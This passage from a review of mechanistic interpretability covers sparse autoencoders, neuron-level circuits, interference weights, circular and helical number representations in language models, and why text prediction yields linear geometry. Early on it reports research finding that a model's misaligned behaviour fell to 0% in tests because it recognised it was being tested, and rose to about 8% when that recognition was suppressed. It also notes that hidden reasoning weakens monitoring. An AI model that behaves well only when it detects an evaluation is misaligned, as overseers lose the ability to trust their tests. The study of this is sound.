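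A network with random weights still gives every token its own vector and passes much of the text's structure to later layers. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that responds to "dog" in a network that has learned nothing. Finding a readable feature is thus not enough to show that a model goes beyond statistics, because the feature may reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model computes from it.

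Some features may still be meaningful despite the results from random models. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing features with those from random models and measuring how abstract they are, since features tied to particular words can also produce high average description scores. Intervention is a stronger test because it shows whether a feature affects the model's output, which a description score does not measure. For example, changing the Golden Gate Bridge feature redirected Claude's conversation.

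Practical tests of sparse autoencoders gave mixed results. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 working on them and later reviewed that work in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team had expected classifiers built from a few interpretable features to handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary probes, but they mostly did not. Attempts to make models unlearn information also went poorly.

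The features also did not beat a simple steering vector when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0% in existing tests because it had become much better at recognising that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed this recognition by subtracting a steering vector made from one contrasting pair of prompts, the rate rose to about 8%.

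The Google DeepMind team still found sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. For example, the autoencoders had helped reveal that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing. The team concluded that a purpose-built dataset works better once researchers know what they want to study.

### The return to neurons

Learned features became popular partly because they seemed to give much smaller circuits than neurons did. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that this advantage came largely from how earlier studies compared the two.

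The researchers tested subject–verb agreement in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" it should do the opposite. For each kind of unit, they estimated every unit's effect on this preference, kept the units with the largest effects and set all the others to their average activation. They then applied the two usual tests, keeping only the circuit and removing only the circuit.

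Earlier comparisons had used the output of the MLP layer, after its second matrix has mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations before that step, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They suggest this works because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives the neurons' axes a special status that the axes of the layer's output lack. A better method of estimating each unit's effect closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect results on both tests.

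Another advantage of neurons is that they are part of the original model, so using them introduces no reconstruction error. But subject-verb agreement in short, uniform sentences is a narrow task, and a small circuit may still be hard to interpret. Two hundred neurons could control the choice of verb while each also serves several other functions.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, made the much broader argument that researchers had misread the original evidence for superposition. Its author, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce some of that evidence. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image model in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They interpreted this as the model storing the car feature in a shared space, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says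 that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of the form needed to support their interpretation.

The image model InceptionV1 had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer, which Cammarata blames on flaws in the architecture and weak tools for studying it. In a later version with an improved architecture but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. The improved model also stayed interpretable across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller versions, a neuron covered one broader concept, such as cars of many kinds, rather than several unrelated ones. Superposition would instead predict that a shortage of neurons forces unrelated concepts to share them.

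Cammarata proposes that many apparently polysemantic neurons develop by "recursive generalization", adding related cases during training. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain the sequence "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its inputs were unrelated.

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, which in such models can be strongly positive or negative. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These figures are preliminary and depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which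 a strict rater could call three topics.

The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each forward pass raised the language-model loss by only 2.9%. Most of the neurons' influence came from their extreme values, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

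To find out what a neuron does, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used its output. They then grouped its activations by these connections into "modes", so two dissimilar inputs can belong to the same mode if the model handles them in the same way. Most neurons had only one mode, or had one mode that accounted for the great majority of their causal effect.

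AI agents also ran experiments on the neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Using the descriptions to simulate strong activations token by token recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron. Text written from the descriptions could activate neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Telling a neuron's passages from random text is fairly easy, but this last test is hard to pass with a vague description.

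Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Even if Cammarata's estimate of 2–4% applied generally, a model with more than a million neurons would have tens of thousands that nobody understands.

### How much depends on the measurement

The 92.2% figure applies only to neurons in the chosen experts. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) notes that Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in those experts, but left untouched a shared expert that processes every token. With this expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share to 12% for the same rise in loss.

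The study also applied the 2.9% limit to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to be kept on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number kept rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the three other families that don't use a mixture-of-experts design, though in one of them it rose only 1.4-fold. Larger models therefore need a smaller share of their neurons on each token, but have more active neurons to explain.

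Average loss can also hide failures on rare inputs. A 2.9% rise could come from small increases on every input or from large increases on a few unusual ones, which might be the ones that matter for safety. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that one original purpose of interpretability research was to anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody had yet seen.

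Neurons may look more consistent when researchers examine what they add to the model instead of what activates them. An MLP neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that contributes "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, though these inputs have little in common. An automatic description of when the neuron is active does not mention "John".

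Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. If a neuron's vector stood for two unrelated outputs, it would tend to add both whenever the neuron was active, so this is evidence against the arbitrary packing of outputs. It does not show how many unrelated inputs a neuron can have. They also found that individual facts were spread across neurons. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of them represented concepts related to the fact.

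*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) found neurons more useful in practical tests than the record of sparse autoencoders might suggest. Neurons selected without labelled examples generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than trained classifiers. The neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did.

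### Interference between the parts

A language model can have superposition in its residual stream and still have readable neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that both are likely in a well-trained model close to full capacity. The residual stream needs much more compression, because every layer reads from it and writes to it. Superposition in the neurons as well would create too much noise, and correcting the errors would probably use more capacity than the superposition saved.

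On this view, the neurons could all be perfectly clear while the connections between them were not. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured such a problem in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. Each input token has a direct connection to each output token, for a total of about 16.8 million connections. The model computes these from two matrices with about 1 million weights each, so it cannot set each connection separately, and improving one disturbs others.

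For example, to complete ACETYLCHOLINE, the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". The strongest direct connection from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this connection makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output. Turner, Wu and Batson call it an interference weight, a useless or harmful connection that exists only as a side effect of the compression. Other paths through the model outweigh it, so the model can still predict "E".

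This example does not depend on finding the right features, because both ends of the connection are ordinary tokens. For the MLP layer, the researchers did need a learned replacement, a transcoder with 4,096 features. They then wrote out all the connections among tokens, positions, features and outputs, and scored them in two ways:

- **Effectiveness** is how much a connection changes the output probabilities.
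- **Helpfulness** is how much the loss rises when researchers remove the connection. A negative value means that the connection does harm.

A connection's size did not predict either score well. Some of the largest connections were useful, such as those from a feature for Chinese text to parts of Chinese characters, while others were interference. The most effective connections, by contrast, were nearly always helpful. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1.

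The model is tiny, and its loss was still falling when training stopped, so these percentages may not carry over to large models. But the cause is that many connections pass through a narrow residual stream, as they do in all transformers. A diagram that joined readable neurons by their largest weights could therefore include connections that never help the model.

### How far complete description has got

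Removing interference still did not make the one-layer model simple. Written out in full, the model has about 331 million connections, roughly 100 times its number of weights. In a random sample, 47.6% of the connections helped on average. Keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take an estimated 2.4% of all connections, or about 8 million, which is still nearly three times the number of weights. Turner, Wu and Batson suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units, and that the right ones would need far fewer connections.

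Researchers can get around interference by explaining one prompt at a time, because they then need to consider only the connections active on that prompt. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) say in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that they worked this way mainly to avoid interference. Such explanations can be detailed, but a connection that matters on one prompt may do nothing, or something else, on another.

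Two of the leading teams no longer treat complete description as their main aim. Google DeepMind announced its change in December 2025, saying that ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole models had made disappointing progress. It cited superposition, the persistent error of learned features, and self-repair, which makes ablations hard to interpret. The team now starts from a practical problem, tries the simplest methods first, and judges its work by measurable success on a task. It does not rule out full reverse-engineering succeeding with more time, but regards it as one uncertain approach among several.

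Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) reports that over the past year the team moved towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, which makes reading its text a less reliable way to catch misbehaviour, so the team wants to monitor activations directly. It also investigates why models have misbehaved in particular incidents.

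Neither change of aim is evidence about whether neurons or learned features are the better units. Only weeks before Anthropic's announcement, Goodfire's researchers published almost the opposite conclusion about the prospects for reverse-engineering. However, a partial description may be enough for monitoring a model or investigating an incident, provided that interventions confirm it.

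## Circular and curved representations, and how models add and count

Sparse autoencoders and steering vectors represent a concept as a single direction along which it can be weaker or stronger. Days of the week do not fit this scheme well. If a model placed Monday to Sunday in order along a line, Sunday would be farthest from Monday, even though Monday comes next. A circle keeps all neighbouring days equally close, but it needs two dimensions, and neither identifies the day by itself. If Monday is at the top of the circle, for example, Tuesday and Sunday are at the same height.

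### Days and months on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed a test for whether such a representation is more than a pair of ordinary directions. The representation passes if no rotation of the axes splits it into independent parts or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude fail because they can vary independently. Dog breeds fail because only one breed's direction is active at a time.

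To search for circles, Engels and colleagues grouped sparse autoencoder features with similar directions and rebuilt the model's activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2 small, days, months and years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. Days and months did the same in Mistral 7B. The researchers found few other examples they could interpret, and they do not know whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

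They then gave three models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". The table shows how many answers were right.

| Model | Days (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Random guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has both circles but did no better than guessing, so finding a circle does not show that a model can calculate with it.

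Engels and colleagues tested whether the circle affected the answer in Llama and Mistral. They fitted a circle to the activations at the word for the day, moved the point to where another day belonged, and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this shifted the model's preference towards the new answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. In Mistral, they also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended on the point's angle. The circle therefore encodes which day the question names.

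It is less clear that positions between the days mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" on a given day moved the activation towards the previous day and "very late" moved it towards the next, as if the circle represented time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced these shifts but found them small. In Llama-3.1-8B, clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as much as clock times did.

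Steering halfway around the circle to the next day changed the hour the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours. A change of the same size outside the plane of the circle moved the prediction by one to two hours, so the model represents time of day in a direction outside that plane. When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation around the circle in equal steps at an early layer, the output changed little near each day and rapidly in between. The circle behaves more like seven separate states than a continuous scale. But days of the week are discrete, and a quantity that varies smoothly might behave differently.

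### The clock method

Five hours after nine o'clock, it is two o'clock. This is addition modulo 12, which means adding the numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 12. Each hour on a clock face covers 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Adding these angles gives 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, the position of 2.

A network can store a point on a circle as two coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle. Two standard identities then give the coordinates of the sum:

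cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.

The coordinates are (0, −1) for 9 and about (−0.87, 0.5) for 5. The identities give (0.5, 0.87), the point at 60 degrees.

To choose an answer, the network can score each candidate by the cosine of the angle between its position and the sum's. The correct answer, 2, scores 1, but its neighbours 1 and 3 each score 0.87, so a little noise could lead to the wrong choice. A second circle helps if each hour moves the position by 150 degrees instead of 30. On that circle, 2 still scores 1, but 1 and 3 each score −0.87. When the scores from both circles are added, the correct answer has a total of 2 and every other answer has at most 1.

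Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this method in small transformers trained only on modular addition. They read it from the weights and activations, and confirmed it by ablating the corresponding periodic components. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the set-up as a one-layer transformer adding numbers modulo 113. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), the networks used three to eight circles with different step sizes.

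The networks first memorised the training examples, then gradually built the circular mechanism, and finally lost the memorised answers. Accuracy on new sums rose abruptly only near the end, a pattern known as grokking, although the mechanism had been growing for some time.

This is one of the most completely decoded computations in any transformer. However, the small network had only one task, with 12,769 possible problems, whereas a language model must also recognise when a text calls for addition, and it uses the same weights for everything else. Even small networks can learn mechanisms other than the clock method when the training settings are different.

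### A helix for ordinary numbers

Ordinary numbers keep growing instead of returning to zero, so a single circle cannot represent them. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed that language models combine circles with a line. As a number increases, its representation goes around the circles while moving along the line, which gives a shape like a coiled spring, or helix. They describe a number a with nine quantities:

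- a itself
- cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The circle of period 2 separates odd from even numbers, and the circle of period 10 gives the last digit. Position on the circle of period 100 changes only slightly from one number to the next, and it gives the approximate size of a number below 100.

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% correctly. In GPT-J, they replaced the real activation at the first number with the nine-quantity helix approximation. At the best layer, this had 86% of the effect of patching in the full activation, compared with 37% for a polynomial with the same number of terms. GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B are base models, so training on text prediction was enough to produce the helix. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports similar periodic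 structure across language models, though how easily a linear classifier can use it depends on the data and the training set-up.

In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9–14 bring the two helices to the final token. MLP layers 14–18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19–27 turn it into a prediction. The model still completed 80% of the prompts with all but 1% of the neurons set to their average values. Calculating those remaining neurons' inputs from the helices, instead of using their real values, preserved about three quarters of that performance.

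Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLP layers use the trigonometric identities, which is the central step in their account, but they could not isolate that calculation. They note that Nanda and colleagues could not isolate it in the small network either. The helix for the sum also had a weaker causal effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B answers "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers, then converting 14 into February. It does not turn the circle of months six steps, as the clock method suggests it might.

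The model combines the month and the number of steps at the final token in layer 18, but the researchers could not find a circle for the resulting month there, only in layers 22–25. When they patched the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Patching from the months question into an addition problem made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114. If answers with an extra hundred count as successes, the model gave the expected sum in over 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month. The model had often calculated the right sum even for questions it got wrong. For example, it could reach 30 for "twenty months after October" but fail to turn that into June.

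This is compatible with the interventions of Engels and colleagues, who changed the activation at the name of the day or month. Later layers can get the month in the question from the circle, even if they then use a different representation to add. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model converts the sum back into a month.

In the layer studied, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, do most of the adding. The model uses the same neurons for ordinary sums, months, weekdays and hours. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero left it at 86%. Each of the 28 is active at regular intervals as the sum increases, and contributes to the circle with the same period.

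Goodfire's *a geometric calculator*, a companion to this study, works through 6 + 8. On a circle of period 5, these numbers are at 1 and 3, which add up to 4. On a circle of period 10, they are at 6 and 8, and their sum, 14, is also at 4. Both positions are consistent with 4, 14 and 24, so the model needs circles with longer periods to distinguish 14 from the other numbers.

### A bag of heuristics

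Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied some of the same models and reached a different conclusion. They examined addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. They argued that these models rely on many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern and slightly raise the scores of numbers that fit it, rather than on a general algorithm or memorised answers.

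In Llama3-8B, one neuron is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. On 226 − 68, it adds support for every number in that range, including the correct answer, 158. Other neurons respond to a number's remainder after division, to a pattern of digits or to two identical numbers, as *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) summarises. The correct number gets support from many neurons, and no single one determines the answer.

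The circuit that Nikankin and colleagues found accounts for 96% of Llama3-8B's performance on problems the model answers correctly. Within that circuit, about 200 neurons in each of the 16 middle and late layers were enough to produce the correct answers. An automatic method assigned 91% of these neurons to a heuristic, though it required only 60% overlap between the problems that activated a neuron and those the heuristic predicted would activate it.

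Ablations support the idea that the neurons work together. Removing all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the relevant problems from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Other heuristics still supported the right answer in many cases. On problems the model got wrong, the relevant heuristics gave weaker combined support to the correct answer, even though there were slightly more of them.

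### Two pathways for 36 + 59

Researchers at Anthropic used learned features instead of neurons to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel pathways. In the approximate pathway, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The other pathway finds the last digit exactly, because a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 leads to one for sums that end in 5. Together, these results give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

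The last-digit feature was also active in texts that contain no written sum. In a list of references, it helped the model predict the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The journal began in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. The reference does not contain a string such as "36 + 59 = 95", so having memorised that string would not explain these results.

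Each of these diagrams covers a single prompt, so they do not provide an overall figure to compare with the 96% reported by Nikankin and colleagues. The model's explanation does not help either. When it was asked how it got 95, its answer described the school method of carrying the one.

### How the three accounts fit together

The three accounts largely describe the same kind of calculation in different units. On a circle of period 10, 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. These angles add up to one full turn plus 180 degrees, which is the position of 5. Haiku's last-digit pathway gives the same result. On a circle of period 100, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, and they add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart there, so a noisy version of this circle gives a rough estimate, like the one in Haiku's other pathway. *Close enough?* (2026)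 describes a similar split in a 2024 study, in which slow waves represented the size of the answer and fast waves represented its remainder.

A neuron that is active whenever the sum ends in 5 is a heuristic in Nikankin and colleagues' sense, but it also responds to a position on a circle. The connection between the two descriptions is direct for the 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, because their activity and output follow the same periods. For Haiku, the connection is inferred from similar results, since nobody has traced its pathways to a number helix.

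Some differences remain. Nikankin and colleagues regard periodic features as only part of the mechanism, and about 45% of the neurons important for each operation were unique to that operation. The helix covers addition well but other operations less completely. When GPT-J multiplied a number by 1.5, patching in the helix had only 66% of the effect of patching in the full activation.

### Counting the characters in a line

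Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict a line break in such text, a model has to compute how many characters the line already contains, but its input tokens do not include character counts. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In their main example, the line had 42 characters and the limit was 50. The next word, "aluminum", needed ten more with its space and full stop, and the model correctly broke the line.

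A linear probe can read the character count almost perfectly (R² = 0.985), even though the model doesn't store it along one direction. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 trace a curve that twists through six dimensions. Researchers call the curve one-dimensional because the count alone fixes a position on it. On a straight line, 150 distinguishable positions would need either very long vectors or very small gaps. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. The curve keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable in only six dimensions, without very long vectors.

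The model uses this representation. Gurnee and colleagues could change whether the model broke the line by replacing the activation's position in the six dimensions with the average for another count. Ablating these dimensions had a large effect only where a line break came next.

At each line break, the model also represents the width of the line that just ended, on a similar curve. Attention heads called boundary heads compare the two curves. Their query and key matrices rotate the curves relative to each other, so that a given count lines up with a slightly larger width. The heads therefore attend strongly to the previous line break when the current line is almost full. Representing the count and the width as single numbers would not work, because an attention score multiplies its inputs, and the product would keep growing with the count.

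One boundary head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Other heads use different offsets, and together the heads distinguish all the distances that matter. Late in the network, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit on the line from words that don't. On real text, a boundary derived from the average activations ranked a true line break above another position 91% of the time.

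In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), an idealised helix fitted a base model's activations poorly over counts from 20 to 300 (R² = 0.18). Ablating the helix's directions had little effect at ordinary line widths but increased the error on wider lines. Gurnee and colleagues did not explain several parts of the task, including how Haiku combines the widths of earlier lines and what it does when they differ.

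### Procedures or stored cases?

A complete table of sums of two numbers below 100 would have 10,000 entries, but a table for last digits needs only 100, and a rough estimate of the total is then enough to determine the other digits. Models seem to store many small facts like these and combine them in a way that also works for sums absent from the training text. People do much the same when they memorise 6 + 9 and use a procedure for larger numbers.

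Llama-3.1-8B's reuse of the same neurons for numbers, months, weekdays and hours is the best evidence that it does more than look up frequent phrases. It also calculates an intermediate value, 14, that appears in neither the question nor the answer. In the terms used earlier, this is inference from context, even though individual neurons resemble entries in a table.

This method differs from the general addition procedure that children learn, which repeats one step for each digit and so works on numbers of any length. The experiments described here involve short numbers, usually represented by one token each, and have not revealed such a step. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026), a small Llama model trained further on arithmetic represented the last digits of the two numbers but almost nothing about the last digit of their sum. Improving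 its number representations did not stop accuracy from collapsing on sums with more digits. Longer numbers are also harder to represent, so the addition step may not be the only cause. These results concern sums that a model answers immediately. A model that writes out intermediate steps can use a different method.

Line-length counting comes closer to a general procedure. The same rotation works for many widths, and Haiku adapted by the third line to every width tested, from 15 to 150 characters. But heads in the first layer only estimate the count. They use the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters each, and then correct for unusually long or short tokens.

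They also depend on learned cues about where a line begins. Inserting "@@", which marks the start of a section in records of code changes, drew some heads' attention away from the real line break and disrupted the prediction. Gurnee and colleagues inserted 180 different two-character strings. Most had only a moderate effect, and many of the most disruptive ones also came from code.

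## Why predicting text produces this geometry

Language models from different developers place the months on a circle and give concepts such as gender a consistent direction, even though the models are trained only to predict text. This geometry comes partly from the formula that turns a model's final vector into probabilities and partly from how often words occur near each other. Some researchers go further and argue that predicting text well requires a model to estimate the hidden state of whatever produces the text.

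### How the output formula favours directions

A language model's last layer uses the softmax formula to turn scores into probabilities, so the odds of "queen" over "king" depend only on λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king)), where λ is the context vector and γ gives each word's output vector. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* that the softmax and the training procedure together lead models to store concepts as directions.

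Their simplified account of language describes each word by a set of yes-or-no concepts, such as "royal" and "female". A context determines some of the next word's concepts but not others. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word is royal, but not whether it is female.

Suppose that the odds of a female word over its male counterpart are the same in every context that leaves gender open. Then, for all such contexts,

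λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king)) = λ · (γ(woman) − γ(man)).

The two differences can then disagree only along directions that none of these contexts use, so apart from those, gender has a single direction. The assumption holds if gender is statistically independent of every other concept. Real text often violates it, because the odds of a male word versus a female one differ between a passage about nurses and a passage about generals.

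Jiang and colleagues therefore add an argument about gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the loss. If the context shows that the ruler is a man, the odds of "queen" over "king" should be close to zero. These odds equal e^(−λ · v), where v = γ(king) − γ(queen), so training can keep lowering the loss by making λ · v larger. Each step changes v by adding vectors for contexts that imply a man and subtracting vectors for contexts that imply a woman. Training on the same contexts also changes the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman". As both differences grow, their random starting values matter less, and both come to point in the direction that best separates the two kinds of context.

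The proof covers a simplified version of the loss, but simulations suggest that the effect is more general. Jiang and colleagues generated artificial data from three to seven concepts with random dependencies between them. After training, the difference vectors for a given concept were almost parallel, with an average cosine of at least 0.97. The theory also predicts that differences between contexts line up with differences between words. In Llama 2, the difference between French and Spanish versions of the same passages lined up better with language differences between words than with most unrelated concepts, though far less closely than in the simulations.

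The argument applies only to the final context vector and the output vectors, so it does not explain why experiments on concepts such as sentiment find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. It also treats all concepts alike, although models represent some relations much more linearly than others.

### Frequent facts and linear relations

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for the cause of these differences in the training text. They studied facts such as the instrument a musician plays. When a model reads "Miles Davis plays the", many layers of nonlinear processing separate its middle-layer vector for Miles Davis, s, from the final vector that produces "trumpet", o. For some relations, a single linear formula,

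o ≈ Ws + b,

nevertheless works for nearly every subject. This is a broader kind of linearity than a concept direction, because the matrix W can send different musicians to different instruments.

To test such a formula, the researchers used it to calculate a change to the vector for Miles Davis that would make the model answer "guitar" instead. They then counted how often each subject and its answer appeared in the same training sequence. For the OLMo models, whose training data are public, they searched about 2 trillion tokens.

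The share of successful edits correlated strongly with the average number of such co-occurrences (r = 0.82), and less strongly with the frequency of the subjects (0.66) or the answers (0.59) alone. Success averaged above 90% for relations whose pairs had co-occurred about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, the threshold was the same early and late in training, so success depended on how often the model had seen the pairs rather than on how long it had trained.

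A model can know a fact without representing it linearly. OLMo-7B named the constellation of a star correctly 84% of the time, but edits to this relation succeeded only 44% of the time. A star and its constellation had co-occurred only about 21 times on average. The model must recall many of these facts in a way that one linear formula does not capture.

Merullo and colleagues also used the quality of the linear formulas and the model's confidence in its answers to estimate how often a term such as "The Beatles" occurred in the training data. The estimates were within a factor of ten about 70% of the time, and the method they had fitted to OLMo worked almost as well on GPT-J.

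These results are correlations, and frequent relations may differ from rare ones in other ways. For instance, facts about countries are both common and unusually regular. Training models on texts that differ only in how often a relation appears would test the effect of frequency directly. Frequency also cannot explain the shape of a representation, such as why months form a circle.

### How co-occurrence makes a circle

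Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive such shapes from a regularity in text. How often two months appear near each other depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. For example, January appears near February about as often as June appears near July. They call this translation symmetry, because shifting both months by the same amount leaves the statistic unchanged.

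Their theory is about static word embeddings, which learn only from pairs of words. For words i and j, let Pᵢⱼ be the probability of finding them near each other, and let Pᵢ and Pⱼ be their separate probabilities. The embeddings approximate a table of scores,

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)],

which are positive for pairs that occur together more often than chance. The dot product of two word vectors comes as close to the pair's score as the number of dimensions allows.

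A small example with invented scores shows how the circle arises. Each season scores 1 with itself, 0.5 with its neighbours and 0.2 with the opposite season:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Spring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Summer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Autumn | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

To find the coordinates, look for patterns across the seasons that the table only rescales. Such a pattern is an eigenvector, and the factor that rescales it is its eigenvalue. Take the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0), which contrasts winter with summer. Multiplying the first row by it gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the other rows give 0, −0.8 and 0. The result is 0.8 times the original pattern. The table has four such patterns:

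| Pattern (winter, spring, summer, autumn) | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 2.2 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 − 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.2 |

To get the word vectors, we scale each pattern to length 1 and multiply it by the square root of its eigenvalue. Each pattern then supplies one coordinate of every vector. The pattern with eigenvalue 2.2 gives every season the same coordinate, 0.74, so it does not distinguish them. The two patterns with eigenvalue 0.8 place winter at (0.63, 0), spring at (0, 0.63), summer at (−0.63, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.63). These points lie on a circle in seasonal order, and their coordinates are the cosine and sine of each season's angle, multiplied by 0.63. The shape is a circle rather than an ellipse because the two eigenvalues are equal. The last pattern adds a small coordinate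 that alternates between 0.22 and −0.22 from one season to the next.

All four coordinates together reproduce the table. For winter and spring, the dot product is 0.74² + 0 + 0 − 0.22², or 0.5.

Karkada and colleagues proved that the same thing happens for any number of evenly spaced points on a cycle. Each coordinate is a sine or cosine wave that completes a whole number of turns per cycle. In Wikipedia, the scores for months fall roughly exponentially with distance, and the size of a wave is then proportional to

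√(2σ / (1 + σ²k²)),

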